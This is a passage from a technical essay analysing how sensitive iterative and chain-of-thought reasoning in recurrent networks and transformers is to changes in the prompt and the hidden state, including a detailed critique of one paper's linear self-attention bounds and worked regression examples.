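*End-to-end Algorithm Synthesis with Recurrent Networks* (Bansal, Emam and colleagues, 2022) introduced the opposite design, called "recall". The network applies one block of layers repeatedly, and each pass receives the problem again along with the current hidden state, as every step does in Wang and colleagues' model. After training on 32-bit prefix sums, networks with recall and a new training method solved over 97% of 512-bit problems, while the older networks solved 0%. Recall accounted for most of the gain, since networks with recall alone reached the same accuracy in about twice as many passes.

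In further tests, Bansal and colleagues disturbed the hidden state and changed the prompt separately. They let networks solve a maze over 50 passes and then replaced the hidden state with zeros, and the networks with recall solved the maze again. When they gave a network with recall the hidden state from a different maze, it returned to the solution of the maze in its prompt. When they moved the maze's end point, the network found the new route within a few passes, and when they flipped one bit of a solved prefix-sum problem, it moved to the new answer. Contraction explains both results if each problem has one fixed point, because the old hidden state then stops mattering and the current prompt determines where the process ends.

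Anil, Pokle and colleagues (2022), in *Path Independent Equilibrium Models Can Better Exploit Test-Time Computation*, call a network path independent if it ends in the same behaviour from any starting state. To measure this, they started a network on one input from its final state for another, and checked whether it still reached its original end state. They also searched for the starting states that would mislead a network most. On 13 × 13 mazes, these reduced a path-dependent network's accuracy from 87% to 0%, while a path-independent network stayed at 100%. The link between path independence and accuracy on harder problems is more than a correlation, because training from random starting states increased both and penalizing path independence reduced both.

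Path independence makes a network robust to its hidden state's history, but it does not protect against a changed prompt. A path-independent network that re-reads a misleading prompt will reach the same misleading fixed point from any initial hidden state.

Looped language models, including one called Parcae, now use the same design at a larger scale. *Parcae* (2026) writes their update as W₁h + W₂e plus a nonlinear part, where e is the embedded input and W₁ and W₂ are matrices. Without the nonlinear part, this is the toy step γh + Cx with matrices in place of the constants. *A Mechanistic Analysis of Looped Reasoning Language Models* (2026) tested 12-layer models with random weights and found that all were unstable without re-reading the input, while most became stable with it. Models with the arrangement of normalization layers used in a model called Ouro were unstable in both cases.

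A trained model may have no fixed point to approach. *Towards Looped Models Done Right, Part II* (Huang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) reports that the hidden states of the model Huginn approach fixed points as the loops continue, but those of another model, Ouro, do not. Training also affects how well a model predicts when it runs for extra loops. Huang and colleagues trained models to run for five loops and then ran them for 64. Perplexity, a measure of prediction error, rose by more than 25% when gradients had passed back through all five loops during training, and by at most 2% when they had passed through only the last two.

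Written chain of thought fits the picture less well than these loops do, because a looped model overwrites a hidden state of fixed size, while written reasoning only grows. Farid (2026) points out in *Large Language Models as Nonlinear Dynamical Systems* that the whole context therefore never returns to an earlier value, and only a part of it, such as the most recent tokens, can settle. This can happen, for example, in a repetition loop, where the model writes the same passage again and again. Farid saw something similar in Qwen3-0.6B, a small reasoning model, which at low sampling temperatures rethought the same step until its token budget ran out. Such a chain has settled without reaching an answer, so the infinite-step limit is best read as describing where reasoning is heading while it still makes progress.

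### When the answer has to change

For some problems, the correct answer depends on every detail of the prompt. The parity of a string of bits, for example, is whether it contains an odd or even number of ones, so flipping any bit changes the answer. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, measure this dependence by average sensitivity, the number of single-bit flips that change the output, averaged over all inputs. For n bits, average sensitivity is n for parity, about √n for a majority vote, and 1 for a function that returns the first bit.

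Transformers have difficulty learning to compute parity in a single pass. Hahn and Rofin prove that, for long inputs, a transformer that computes parity must be brittle, meaning that tiny random changes to its weights substantially change its output. They trained models on strings of 4 to 30 bits and found that brittleness increased with length for parity but hardly at all for less sensitive functions.

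Intermediate steps remove the difficulty by having the model write down the parity of the first bit, then of the first two, and so on. For 1011 the running parities are 1, 1, 0, 1, and each depends only on the previous one and the next bit. Hahn and Rofin prove that the sensitivity of each step stays below a fixed limit however long the string is, and in their experiment brittleness remained low even at around 300 bits. *How Far Can Transformers Reason?* (2024) used the same kind of scratchpad to teach a transformer the parity of the first 200 bits in a string of 400.

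Splitting the parity calculation into small steps leaves the final answer exactly as sensitive to each bit as before. If the first bit of 1011 flips, the running parities change from 1, 1, 0, 1 to 0, 0, 1, 0. Each step has to preserve the full difference. If each step halved it instead, the first of 20 bits would have about two millionths of its original effect on the final state, and the information about that bit would in practice be lost. Contractions, which are steps that shrink differences, are therefore unsuitable for a chain that reads each bit once.

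A process that re-reads its input on every pass can settle on an answer and still be fully sensitive to that input. One example holds all the running parities of an n-bit string at once and, on each pass, recomputes every entry from the bit at that position and the entry to its left. A wrong entry makes its right-hand neighbour wrong on the next pass, so an error moves along the string at full size until it passes the end. After n passes, all the entries are correct, whatever the starting state. The largest factor by which one pass can multiply a difference is exactly 1, so this process settles without being a contraction. It does meet Labovich's condition on eigenvalues, since its eigenvalues are all zero. The behaviour of Bansal and colleagues' networks fits this rule, as they took longer to recover when the flipped bit was nearer the start of the string.

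The constant C does not distinguish this required sensitivity from sensitivity to wording. It has to be large enough to cover the changes that matter, so the bound permits an equally large response to any other change of the same size. Suppose a prompt has two coordinates, x₁ for the quantities in a problem and x₂ for its wording, and the step is 0.5h + x₁ + 0.01x₂. Changing the quantities by 0.1 shifts the fixed point by 0.2, while changing the wording by 0.1 shifts it by 0.002. C is almost exactly 1, so the bound is 0.2 for both changes.

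Separate constants for quantities and wording would work in this example, but real prompts don't have fixed coordinates for each. Suppose the problem about Herman's bird seed also mentions a neighbour with three cats. Changing "three" to "four" leaves the answer the same, but it would change the answer if the last line asked how many cats the neighbour owns.

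## Linear self-attention and the size of embeddings and hidden states

The bounds so far take γ and C as given. Wang and colleagues calculate both for linear self-attention (LSA), a simplified attention layer, to find out what determines them. They conclude that reasoning becomes less robust as the norms of embeddings and hidden states increase. This is true of LSA, but the layer no longer provides a guarantee at the norms they measured in real models. Real transformers also rescale their vectors before attention, which can reverse the relationship.

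### Attention without the softmax

An attention layer gives each pair of tokens a score, calculated from the product of their vectors. The scores decide how much each token contributes to the update of another. In a standard transformer, a function called the softmax first turns the scores into positive weights that add up to 1. If we merge the learned matrices in pairs, the layer computes

E + W^PV E · softmax(Eᵀ W^KQ E / ρ)

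Each column of E holds one token's vector, W^PV and W^KQ are the merged matrices, and ρ is a scaling factor. LSA leaves out the softmax:

E + W^PV E · (Eᵀ W^KQ E) / ρ

Suppose two tokens have scores of 2 and 1, and ρ is 1. Softmax converts these to weights of 0.73 and 0.27, while LSA uses the scores directly as weights. If every vector doubles in length, the scores rise to 8 and 4. The softmax weights become 0.98 and 0.02, which still add up to 1, so the layer continues to average the tokens' vectors. In LSA, the weights are four times as large and the vectors they multiply are twice as long, so the update grows eightfold.

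LSA is popular in theoretical work because its output is a polynomial, which we can differentiate by hand. *Transformers learn in-context by gradient descent* (2022) found that a trained LSA layer performs like one step of gradient descent.

### The trained weights

Wang and colleagues take their weights from Zhang, Frei and Bartlett (2023), who trained LSA on regression problems in *Trained Transformers Learn Linear Models In-Context*. Each prompt contains N examples, each pairing an input vector z with a label y = wᵀz. The hidden vector w changes from prompt to prompt. The last column of E contains a new input with a zero in place of its label, which the layer must predict.

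Zhang, Frei and Bartlett proved that training by gradient flow (gradient descent with infinitely small steps), from suitable starting weights, leads to

W^KQ = t^(−1/4) [Γ⁻¹, 0; 0, 0]

W^PV = t^(1/4) [0, 0; 0, 1]

The semicolons separate the rows of blocks, and t is the trace of Γ⁻², the sum of its diagonal entries. The matrix Γ depends on the covariance Λ of the inputs, which describes how widely they spread in each direction:

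Γ = (1 + 1/N)Λ + (tr(Λ)/N)I

When N is large, Γ is close to Λ. The inverse of Γ corrects for the spread of the inputs. In one dimension, suppose w is 3 and the inputs have variance 4. The average of the product yz is then 3 × 4 = 12, and dividing by 4 recovers w.

To turn this layer into a reasoning step, Wang and colleagues replace the table of examples with a single column that has the hidden state h on top and the prompt x below. Here h replaces the regression inputs and x replaces the labels, so the 1 in W^PV becomes an identity matrix. The theorem covers regression with single-number labels, and nobody has shown that training on multi-step reasoning would lead to the same weights, although Wang and colleagues present them as the weights any well-trained LSA must have.

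They also make two changes to the layer. They set ρ to 1, citing Zhang, Frei and Bartlett, although that paper sets it to N. They also multiply the layer's copy of its input, the E at the start of the formula, by a residual coefficient η between 0 and 1. This coefficient would not affect the prediction in the regression problem, where the copied label is zero, but the reasoning model needs it because the bound on γ cannot fall below 1 when η = 1.

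### One reasoning step

With a single column, the score is one number, t^(−1/4) hᵀΓ⁻¹h. The matrix W^PV removes h and multiplies x by t^(1/4). The two powers of t cancel, so the step returns

upper half: ηh

lower half: (η + hᵀΓ⁻¹h)x

This output has twice as many entries as h, so it cannot serve directly as the next hidden state, and Wang and colleagues don't say which part to use. If we keep only the upper half, which does not depend on the prompt, a chain that starts from h = 0 stays at 0. Keeping the lower half gives a usable chain, h_k = (η + h_{k−1}ᵀΓ⁻¹h_{k−1})x, in which the hidden state is always a multiple of the prompt.

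The chain built from the lower half becomes more sensitive as the prompt vector grows. In one dimension, with Γ = 1 and η = 0.5, each step replaces h with x(0.5 + h²). The hidden state settles at 0.293 for x = 0.5, 0.392 for x = 0.6 and 0.613 for x = 0.7, so the second increase of 0.1 has more than twice the effect of the first. There is no fixed point when x is above about 0.707. For x = 1, the hidden states are 0.5, 0.75, 1.06, 1.63, 3.15 and 10.4, and they keep growing.

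### The two Lipschitz constants

Lemma 1 of Wang and colleagues bounds C and γ for prompts with norm at most R_x and hidden states with norm at most R_h. Let s be the norm of Γ⁻¹, which is the largest factor by which Γ⁻¹ can stretch a vector. Then s equals 1 divided by the smallest eigenvalue of Γ, so it depends on the direction in which the training data vary least.

For C, we hold h fixed and change the prompt by v. Only the lower half of the output changes, by (η + hᵀΓ⁻¹h)v. Since hᵀΓ⁻¹h is at most sR_h²,

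C ≤ η + sR_h²

For γ, we hold x fixed and make a very small change v to the hidden state. The upper half changes by ηv. The lower half changes by 2(hᵀΓ⁻¹v)x, whose length is at most 2R_x sR_h‖v‖. The two halves occupy separate coordinates, so their lengths combine by Pythagoras's theorem:

γ ≤ √(η² + 4R_x²s²R_h²)

If only the lower half continues to the next step, the bound on γ is just 2R_x sR_h.

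The published formulas contain an extra factor, α⁻¹, next to s. It comes from powers of t that should have cancelled, and the paper's definitions of α in Lemma 1 and Theorem 2 are reciprocals of each other. If Γ is the identity matrix in 4,096 dimensions, t^(1/4) is 8, so the printed Lemma 1 makes the term sR_h² eight times too large and Theorem 2 makes it eight times too small. Lemma 1 remains valid, but the radius in Theorem 2 is no longer guaranteed. The formulas below omit this factor.

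Both bounds also require the hidden states to stay within R_h throughout the chain, which is an assumption about the outcome of the reasoning. The example with x = 1 violates this assumption for every choice of R_h.

### Theorem 2

Wang and colleagues insert these constants into their general formula for the tolerable radius. Writing β for sR_h², they obtain Theorem 2:

‖δ‖ ≤ (1 − γ)R / (η + β + A(1 − γ)(1 + β)γ^K)

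Here A limits the difference between the hidden states before the first step, relative to ‖δ‖. Direct substitution gives a different denominator:

η + β + (A(1 − γ) − (η + β))γ^K

The printed coefficient of γ^K is larger than in the direct version, so the printed radius is smaller than necessary but still safe. The printed coefficient is also always positive, so the printed radius grows with the number of steps for every positive A. In the direct version, the coefficient is positive and the radius grows only if A exceeds (η + β)/(1 − γ), the same threshold as in the general bound.

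The next table uses η = 0.4, β = 0.6, γ = 0.5 and R = 0.3.

| Steps | Direct substitution, A = 0 | Direct substitution, A = 1 | Theorem 2 as printed, A = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.300 | 0.200 | 0.107 |
| 2 | 0.200 | 0.171 | 0.125 |
| 3 | 0.171 | 0.160 | 0.136 |
| 5 | 0.155 | 0.152 | 0.146 |
| Limit | 0.150 | 0.150 | 0.150 |

In this example, the radius appears to grow only because the denominator is looser. Both runs start from h = 0, so A can be arbitrarily close to zero, which makes the printed radius 0.15 at every length. Theorem 2 therefore adds no support for the claim that more steps increase tolerance.

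### What each quantity does to the radius

As the number of steps grows, the radius in every version approaches (1 − γ)R/(η + β). To see the effect of each quantity, we change one at a time, starting from R = 0.3, R_x = 0.25, R_h = 1, s = 0.6 and η = 0.4, which give the constants used above.

| Change | γ | C | Limiting radius |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.150 |
| R doubled | 0.50 | 1.0 | 0.300 |
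| R_x doubled | 0.72 | 1.0 | 0.084 |
| R_h doubled | 0.72 | 2.8 | 0.030 |
| Γ doubled | 0.43 | 0.7 | 0.245 |
| η raised to 0.6 | 0.67 | 1.2 | 0.082 |

The tolerance R only scales the result. A longer prompt vector raises γ, because any change in the score multiplies the whole prompt. A longer hidden state also raises γ, and it raises C because the score grows with the square of the hidden state's length. A larger η raises both constants because more of the input passes through unchanged. Wang and colleagues describe these four effects correctly.

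The paper gets the effect of Γ backwards. It describes Γ as the covariance of the training data and concludes that less consistent data, which have a larger covariance, make a model more sensitive. But the formulas contain Γ⁻¹, which shrinks as Γ grows, so more varied data enlarge the radius under either of the paper's definitions of α.

In practice, more varied training data would probably come with longer hidden states. hᵀΓ⁻¹h measures the hidden state relative to the spread of the data, so a vector of length 10 is huge if the training vectors had length 1 but ordinary if they had length 10. If every vector doubles in length, both in training and in use, Γ quadruples while γ and C stay the same. Zhang, Frei and Bartlett found a related weakness in the regression problem: a trained LSA generalizes to new tasks but not to inputs whose covariance differs from that in training. Doubling the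 example inputs would quadruple its prediction, although the correct answer stays the same. In their experiments, larger transformers with a softmax handled such changes better.

### The guarantee at realistic sizes

In Wang and colleagues' experiments, output fluctuation jumped when the norm of the input embedding rose from 60 to 70, and most hidden states had norms between 140 and 150. Take R_x = 65, R_h = 145 and η = 0.5. For the bound on γ to be below 1, we need

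0.25 + (2 × 65 × 145 × s)² < 1

so s must be below 0.000046. The smallest eigenvalue of Γ would then have to exceed about 21,800.

The covariance of training data of this size can't have such an eigenvalue. The eigenvalues of a set of vectors' covariance add up to at most the vectors' average squared length. For vectors of length 145, that sum is at most 145² = 21,025, which is less than the smallest eigenvalue alone would need to be. With 4,096 dimensions, a typical width for models of about 8 billion parameters, the smallest eigenvalue of Λ is at most 21,025/4,096, or about 5.1. When N is large, Γ is close to Λ, so s is at least about 0.19 and the bound on γ is at least about 3,700. The bound is larger if the hidden states are spread unevenly. Even with N = 1, where the trace term in Γ lowers γ the most, γ is about 1.03.

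The chain is unstable, although γ alone can't show this because it is only an upper limit. If the training data is spread equally in all directions, a prompt of length 65 gives hidden states of length 32.5 after one step, about 13,400 after two and more than 2 billion after three. Hidden states in real models don't grow like this. For LSA with these weights, the assumption that hidden states stay within R_h fails at the second step.

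Part of the problem is the choice ρ = 1. With ρ = N, as in the original regression model, the bound on γ would be below 1 for N ≥ 144 if the data spread equally in all directions. But the original model divides by N to average a sum over N examples. Dividing a single column by N nearly removes the attention term, and as N grows, the output of each step approaches ηx regardless of the hidden state.

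Theorem 2 as stated therefore gives no guarantee for models with vectors of the measured size. Wang and colleagues' estimates of γ for real models are all below 1, but they come from fitting their general bound to data, not from Lemma 1, so they don't resolve this problem with the LSA calculation. The theorem might still be right that longer vectors make a model more sensitive, but that depends on how closely real attention resembles LSA.

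### Restoring the softmax

Kim, Papamakarios and Mnih (2020) proved in *The Lipschitz Constant of Self-Attention* that standard attention has no Lipschitz constant that holds for inputs of every size. They consider a token whose vector is zero, so all its attention scores are zero and it gives every token equal weight. Moving this token slightly away from zero shifts weight from some tokens to others, which changes the output more if those tokens are far apart. In one dimension, the rate of change includes the variance of the tokens, which has no upper limit.

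For example, if three tokens are at 0, r and −r, and each score is the product of two tokens, the first token's output changes at a rate of 2r²/3 + 1/3 as that token moves. The rate is 1 for r = 1, 67 for r = 10 and 6,667 for r = 100. This quadratic growth resembles that of the term sR_h² in LSA.

The resemblance ends when the first token moves away from zero. When it reaches 1 and the others stay at 10 and −10, the softmax gives more than 99.9% of the weight to the token at 10. A further small movement hardly affects the weights, and the rate of change falls from 67 to about 0.009. In LSA, where the weights can grow without limit, the rate would be 200 at 0 and 203 at 1.

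*How Smooth Is Attention?* (Castin, Ablin and Peyré, 2023) shows that this holds more generally. For a fixed number of tokens and very large vectors, attention's local sensitivity has a bound that no longer depends on the vectors' size, except at a negligible set of special inputs such as the zero token. When the number of tokens is unlimited, worst-case sensitivity can grow faster than exponentially with vector size. Larger vectors can therefore make attention far more sensitive or almost insensitive, depending on how they are arranged.

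Attention in real models is not saturated to this degree. In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) measured how evenly a 1.5-billion-parameter reasoning model spreads its attention, on a scale where 0 means all the weight is on one token and 1 means the weights are equal. Values ranged from 0.4 to 0.8, so a change in the input can still redirect attention. The largest factor by which each attention layer could multiply a small change was above 1.

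Wang and colleagues cover softmax attention in Theorem 3, which has the same form as Theorem 2 but replaces s with a product of the softmax's Lipschitz constant and the norms of the attention layer's weight matrices. They take the matching form as evidence that their conclusions carry over to nonlinear attention.

As Jaca and colleagues explain, changing the input changes both the attention weights and the vectors they average. The lemma behind Theorem 3, however, includes only the change in the attention weights. Suppose the query weights are zero, so that attention always averages h and x equally, and let η be 0.5 and the other weights 1. The output for x is then 0.5x + (h + x)/2, so changing x by 0.1 changes the output by 0.1, but the lemma allows a change of at most 0.05. A corrected bound would need another term that depends on the weight matrices but not on R_x or R_h.

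It is debatable whether the missing global constant matters in practice. *Memory Limitations of Prompt Tuning in Transformers* (2025) calls it a minor limitation, because a model can receive only finitely many inputs and their vectors are therefore bounded. This ensures that some constant exists, but the same is true of any function on a finite set of inputs, even one whose answer changes with every typo. Kim and colleagues point out that knowing a constant exists helps little if it may be very large.

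Attention's sensitivity depends on text length as well as vector size. Castin and colleagues found that in BERT and GPT-2, local sensitivity on ordinary text grew with roughly the fourth root of the number of tokens, so attention was about twice as sensitive on a text 16 times as long. On inputs they designed to be difficult, it grew with the square root, so the same increase in length would make attention four times as sensitive. Each reasoning step lengthens the text, so γ and C may rise along the chain, whereas Wang and colleagues treat them as fixed.

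Stacking layers loosens such bounds further. *Training Transformers with Enforced Lipschitz Constants* (2025) trained transformers to stay within a known Lipschitz bound, and found that the bound rises rapidly with depth unless the weight matrices have unit norm. Its models had a maximum activation of 50 to 110, compared with 148,000 in an ordinary model, but their Lipschitz bounds were still too high to give a useful guarantee.

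### What normalization does to length

Modern transformers normalize each token's vector before applying attention. A common method, RMSNorm, divides the vector by its length and multiplies it by √d, where d is the number of entries. It then applies a learned scaling factor to each entry. With 4,096 entries, every vector has length 64 before the learned scaling, whether its original length was 65 or 130, so attention never receives the original length. Castin and colleagues note that RMSNorm followed by attention is equivalent to placing every vector on a sphere of radius 1 and applying attention with adjusted weights.

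Jaca and colleagues give the Jacobian of RMSNorm, leaving out the learned factors:

(√d/‖x‖)(I − xxᵀ/‖x‖²)

The bracket removes any part of a change that only makes the vector longer or shorter. The fraction in front scales the rest in inverse proportion to the vector's length. A small change of size 1 perpendicular to the vector becomes a change of about 0.98 in the input to attention if the vector has length 65, and about 0.49 if it has length 130.

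Adding normalization to LSA reverses the result of Lemma 1. If attention uses normalized h and x, it contributes at most 2s d^(3/2)/‖h‖ to γ, instead of 2sR_xR_h. This bound doesn't depend on the size of the prompt's embedding, and a larger hidden state makes attention less sensitive to a change of a given size.

Wang and colleagues see normalization as support for their theorem, since it keeps hidden states short. They analyze it only informally, and they acknowledge that it can amplify noise when the entries of a vector vary unusually little. This amplification comes from the same Jacobian, and it means that smaller vectors can be less robust.

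A vector's length still has some influence in a real transformer. The residual connection adds each layer's output to the unnormalized vector, so an update of a given size changes the direction of a longer vector less. Changes in the input also travel along this path without being normalized. In the model that Jaca and colleagues tested, a small change grew rapidly in the first few layers, levelled off in the middle and shrank in the last few. A bound for a single LSA layer cannot determine the combined effect of all these parts. Wang and colleagues report that output fluctuation rises with both norms, and they use the norms to choose prompts, but only their measurements support this relationship.

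### Absolute and relative changes

If attention depends only on the direction of a vector, it is natural to measure a prompt change by its size relative to the vector, ‖δ‖/‖x‖. Wang and colleagues argue for using the absolute size, ‖δ‖, instead, on the grounds that a model's decision depends on the absolute values of its output. In a multiple-choice question, the model picks the option with the highest logit (the raw score that the softmax turns into a probability). If two options have logits of 100 and 99, raising the lower one by 2 changes the answer, even though that is only about 2% of its value.

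This is a good argument for measuring logits in absolute terms, but Theorem 2 concerns embeddings and hidden states. Models such as Llama normalize the last hidden state before computing logits. A shift of 10 perpendicular to the hidden state therefore changes the logits about half as much when the hidden state has length 290 as when it has length 145. So the absolute change in the logits depends on the size of the shift relative to the length of the hidden state.

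Even without normalization, the tolerance R would depend on the hidden state's length. If a hidden state gives two options logits of 2 and 1, doubling its length gives them logits of 4 and 2. This doubles the gap between them, and with it the shift in the hidden state needed to change the answer. Theorem 2 keeps R fixed while R_h grows, so it accounts for the extra sensitivity of longer vectors but not for the wider gap between answers that can come with them.

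## A regression model in which the whole chain can be computed

LSA can also process a prompt that lists examples, one per column, as in the regression problem its weights came from. Every step of a chain then has an exact formula, so we can follow a change from the prompt to the final answer without a bound. In a well-trained model, longer reasoning removes errors in the hidden state but lets errors in the prompt take full effect. If the model was trained on too few tasks, extra steps can make both kinds of error grow.

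### Gradient descent in a single layer

In the regression problem, known as in-context linear regression, each example has an input x and a label y = wᵀx, with weights w that the model has to infer. The pairs (1, 2) and (3, 6), for instance, imply that w is 2. (In this section, x stands for one example's input and not for the whole prompt.)

In *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought*, Huang, Wang and Lee (2025) have the model write down w itself over several steps. The first estimate, ŵ, is zero, and each step appends a new one to the text. The estimate therefore acts as the hidden state and the examples as the prompt.

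A column for an example contains x and y, while a column for an estimate contains ŵ and a 1 that marks it as an estimate. All other entries are zero. With suitable weights, an LSA layer improves the latest estimate in two stages. W^KQ gives every example the score xᵀŵ − y, which is the error that the estimate makes on that example. W^PV then multiplies each example's input by −η, and the layer adds up the results, weighted by the scores. After dividing by the number of examples, n, the layer returns

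ŵ − (η/n) × (the sum of x(xᵀŵ − y) over all examples)

This is one step of gradient descent on the squared prediction error, and η is now the step size.

Earlier estimates have no effect on the new one, because their columns contain no x or y and so get a score of zero. The next step therefore depends on the reasoning so far only through the latest estimate, and γ can be below 1 even though the text keeps growing.

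### One example, four changes

Suppose η is 0.5 and the prompt contains a single example, x = 1, y = 2. Each step replaces ŵ with 0.5ŵ + 0.5y, so the estimates are 1, 1.5, 1.75 and so on, approaching 2. The table shows how far four changes move these estimates.

| Change | Step 1 | Step 2 | Step 3 | Step 10 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Label 2.1 instead of 2 | 0.05 | 0.075 | 0.0875 | 0.0999 | 0.1 |
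| First estimate too high by 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.0008 | 0 |
| Example (1.2, 2.4) instead of (1, 2) | 0.44 | 0.343 | 0.206 | 0.002 | 0 |
| Input 1.1 instead of 1 | 0.1 | 0.0345 | −0.0439 | −0.180 | −0.182 |

The effect of the changed label grows with every step. Each step halves the existing shift and adds 0.05, so with γ = 0.5 and C = 0.5 the shift equals Wang and colleagues' bound at every length. A short chain looks more robust here only because it has used the label less. After one step the estimate is 1, still far from the correct 2, and the shift is 5% of the estimate, as it is at every later step.

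An error in the estimate halves at each step and eventually disappears, because the example in the prompt still implies a weight of 2. Longer reasoning therefore removes errors in the estimate, but it also makes the estimate fully reflect any errors in the prompt's data.

The third change most resembles a rewording. It multiplies the input and the label by 1.2, which alters the numbers but not the correct answer. Its effect disappears because both prompts have the same fixed point and differ only in how fast the estimates approach it. The fixed point stays the same because nothing else in the prompt conflicts with the example. If the prompt contains (1, 2) and (1, 3), the estimates approach a compromise of 2.5. Replacing the first pair with (1.2, 2.4) gives that pair more influence and lowers the limit to 2.41. A change that preserves an example's meaning can therefore have a lasting effect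 if the prompt contains conflicting information.

The fourth change first raises the estimate and later lowers it. A larger input speeds up the early steps but also lowers the weight needed to produce the label 2. The final shift is larger than the first, although anyone who compared only the first two steps would conclude that reasoning was removing the effect.

Changing an input can also make the chain unstable. Each step multiplies the error in the estimate by 1 − ηx², so the error shrinks only if ηx² is between 0 and 2. With η = 0.5 and the example (2, 4), the factor is −1, and the estimate alternates between 4 and 0 forever. With any larger input, the estimate overshoots the answer by more at each step.

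### What repeated steps add

With several weights, the number 1 − ηx² becomes the matrix I − (η/n)XXᵀ, where the n columns of X are the example inputs. Errors shrink at different rates in different directions, depending on how much the examples vary in each direction.

Without a chain, a single LSA layer can do no better than one gradient step. Huang and colleagues prove that the best step size is then n/(n + d + 1), where n is the number of examples and d is the number of weights. Their formulas imply that this step leaves, on average, a fraction (d + 1)/(n + d + 1) of the initial squared error, which is about 35% for 10 weights and 20 examples. If the same layer can write intermediate estimates, it can make the error very small in a number of steps proportional to log d, provided that n exceeds d by a logarithmic factor.

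Huang and colleagues also prove that a model can learn this procedure. They train it on correct sequences of gradient steps and show that, from suitable starting weights, training produces almost exactly the layer described above. During testing, the model continues from its own slightly wrong estimates, but each step shrinks the errors from earlier steps, so the total error stays bounded. In *Quantifying the Stability of Multi-Step Reasoning via Error Amplification*, Li and colleagues reach the same conclusion from the step's Jacobian.

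The trained model also works on inputs that vary more or less than those in training, as long as η times their variance in every direction is between 0 and 2 and not close to either. This is the same stability condition as in the one-variable case.

### When training has covered too few tasks

Huang and colleagues assume unlimited training data, so their layer learns a nearly perfect update. Takanami and Pehlevan (2026), in *An Asymptotic Theory of Chain-of-Thought in In-Context Learning*, analyze the case where data are limited. Their layer uses a learned matrix A in place of the fixed step size. It is trained to predict a task's weights in one step, using M training tasks that each have their own weights and L examples. At test time, the layer applies the same update repeatedly to a new task.

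Let e_k be the true weights minus the estimate after k steps. If the labels in the prompt are exact, each step multiplies this error by a matrix R (unrelated to the tolerance R of earlier sections):

e_k = Rᵏw, where R = I − AS/α

Here S is XXᵀ. With D weights, L examples and M training tasks, α = L/D is the number of examples per weight, and τ = M/D, which Takanami and Pehlevan call task diversity, is the number of training tasks per weight. For example, with 50 weights, 100 examples and 150 training tasks, α is 2 and τ is 3.

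They then let D, L and M grow together while the two ratios stay fixed. In this limit, the average squared error depends only on k, α, τ and the noise in the training labels. For τ above 1, the error's behaviour in long chains depends on whether α exceeds 1 and whether τ exceeds a critical value, τ_c.

| Regime | Condition | Squared error in a long chain |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential decay | α > 1, τ > τ_c | Shrinks toward 0 by a nearly constant factor per step |
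| Polynomial decay | α > 1, τ = τ_c | Shrinks in proportion to 1/√k |
| Saturation | α < 1, τ > τ_c | Settles at a level above 0 |
| Overthinking | τ < τ_c | Grows without limit, often after an initial fall |

In the first regime, more examples make each step more effective. If training tasks are unlimited and their labels exact, each step eventually multiplies the squared error by about 0.64 when α is 4, and by about 0.22 when α is 16. At the boundary, the error falls much more slowly, and halving the squared error requires quadrupling the number of steps.

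Saturation occurs because the prompt doesn't contain enough information to determine w. With half as many examples as weights, the examples determine only half of the directions in which w can vary. Half of the initial squared error therefore remains however long the chain is, even after unlimited training.

Overthinking arises because a few directions can get worse while most improve. For example, suppose ten directions each start with a squared error of 1, and each step multiplies the error by 0.5 in nine of them and by −1.1 in the tenth. The total squared error falls from 10 to 3.46, 2.03 and 1.91 over the first three steps, then rises to 2.18 at the fourth and exceeds 45 after 20. An imperfectly learned A can produce a direction like the tenth, where one step adds little error but repeated steps compound it.

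The best chain length in this regime depends on how far the task diversity in training, τ, falls below the boundary, τ_c. Close to the boundary, it is proportional to 1/(τ_c − τ), so halving the shortfall doubles the best length. The lowest squared error the model can reach is inversely proportional to the square root of the best length, so when that length doubles, the error falls by only about 29%.

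The critical value τ_c depends on α in a surprising way. When the training labels are exact, the formula for τ_c simplifies to 2(1 + α)/(1 − α) for α below 1 and to 1 + (α + 3)/(α(α − 1)) for α above 1. It grows without limit as α approaches 1 from either side. Take τ = 6.5 and let the number of examples increase:

| Examples per weight, α | τ_c | Result for τ = 6.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 | Error settles at 61% of its initial value |
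| 1.5 | 7 | Error eventually grows without limit |
| 2 | 3.5 | Error falls to zero |

Tripling the number of examples from α = 0.5 thus makes a stable chain unstable, and adding a few more makes it stable again. Takanami and Pehlevan note that a model with more examples can do better than one with fewer in short chains but worse in long ones.

The decay rate is proved for unlimited training tasks. The regimes are derived using standard methods for large random matrices, and not every step is fully proved, but the predictions agree closely with simulations. In longer chains, the simulated error tends to rise above the prediction, though this gap narrows as D increases.

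### Noisy labels in the prompt

So far the labels in the test prompt have been exact. Takanami and Pehlevan also consider labels with random errors, written as a vector ξ with one entry per example. The error in the estimate becomes

e_k = Rᵏw − (I − Rᵏ)S†Xξ

S†, the pseudoinverse of S, acts as an ordinary inverse in the directions that the examples cover. S†Xξ is therefore the weight vector that best fits the label errors on their own.

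The first term is the part of the answer still missing from the model's estimate, and the second is the noise already included in it. In a stable chain with α above 1, Rᵏ shrinks to zero, so the first term disappears and the second approaches its full size. In the one-variable example, R = 0.5 and ξ = 0.1, so after one step e₁ is 0.5 × 2 − 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.95. This matches an estimate of 1.05 when the true weight is 2.

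If the label errors have variance σ², they add σ²/(α − 1) to the final squared error. For σ² = 0.01, this added error is 0.01 when α is 2 and 0.1 when α is 1.1, compared with a starting squared error of 1. Extra examples reduce it by averaging out the noise, but extra steps don't.

Noise in the label can also shorten the best chain. If the single label in the one-variable example has a random error with variance 1, the expected squared error is 1.25 after one step, 0.81 after two and 0.83 after three, and it keeps rising toward 1. From the third step on, each step adds more error by fitting the noise than it otherwise removes. The chain is stable throughout, so the best length of two steps doesn't indicate a badly learned update.

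Changing a label in the prompt, however much, can't make a stable chain unstable, because R contains only the learned matrix A and the example inputs. Changing an input can move the chain across the stability boundary, as the example with x = 2 showed. Noise in the training labels also moves the boundary, because it affects what the layer learns. For α = 2, Takanami and Pehlevan's formula gives a τ_c of 3.5 when the training labels are exact and about 1.4 when their errors have variance 1. Noisier training labels lead to smaller updates, which are less likely to overshoot.

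The formula holds for any ξ, including a deliberate edit. The estimates from the original and edited prompts differ by exactly (I − Rᵏ)S†Xξ, whereas Wang and colleagues give an upper bound. Below τ_c, some entries of Rᵏ grow without limit as k increases, and the effect of an edit typically grows with them.

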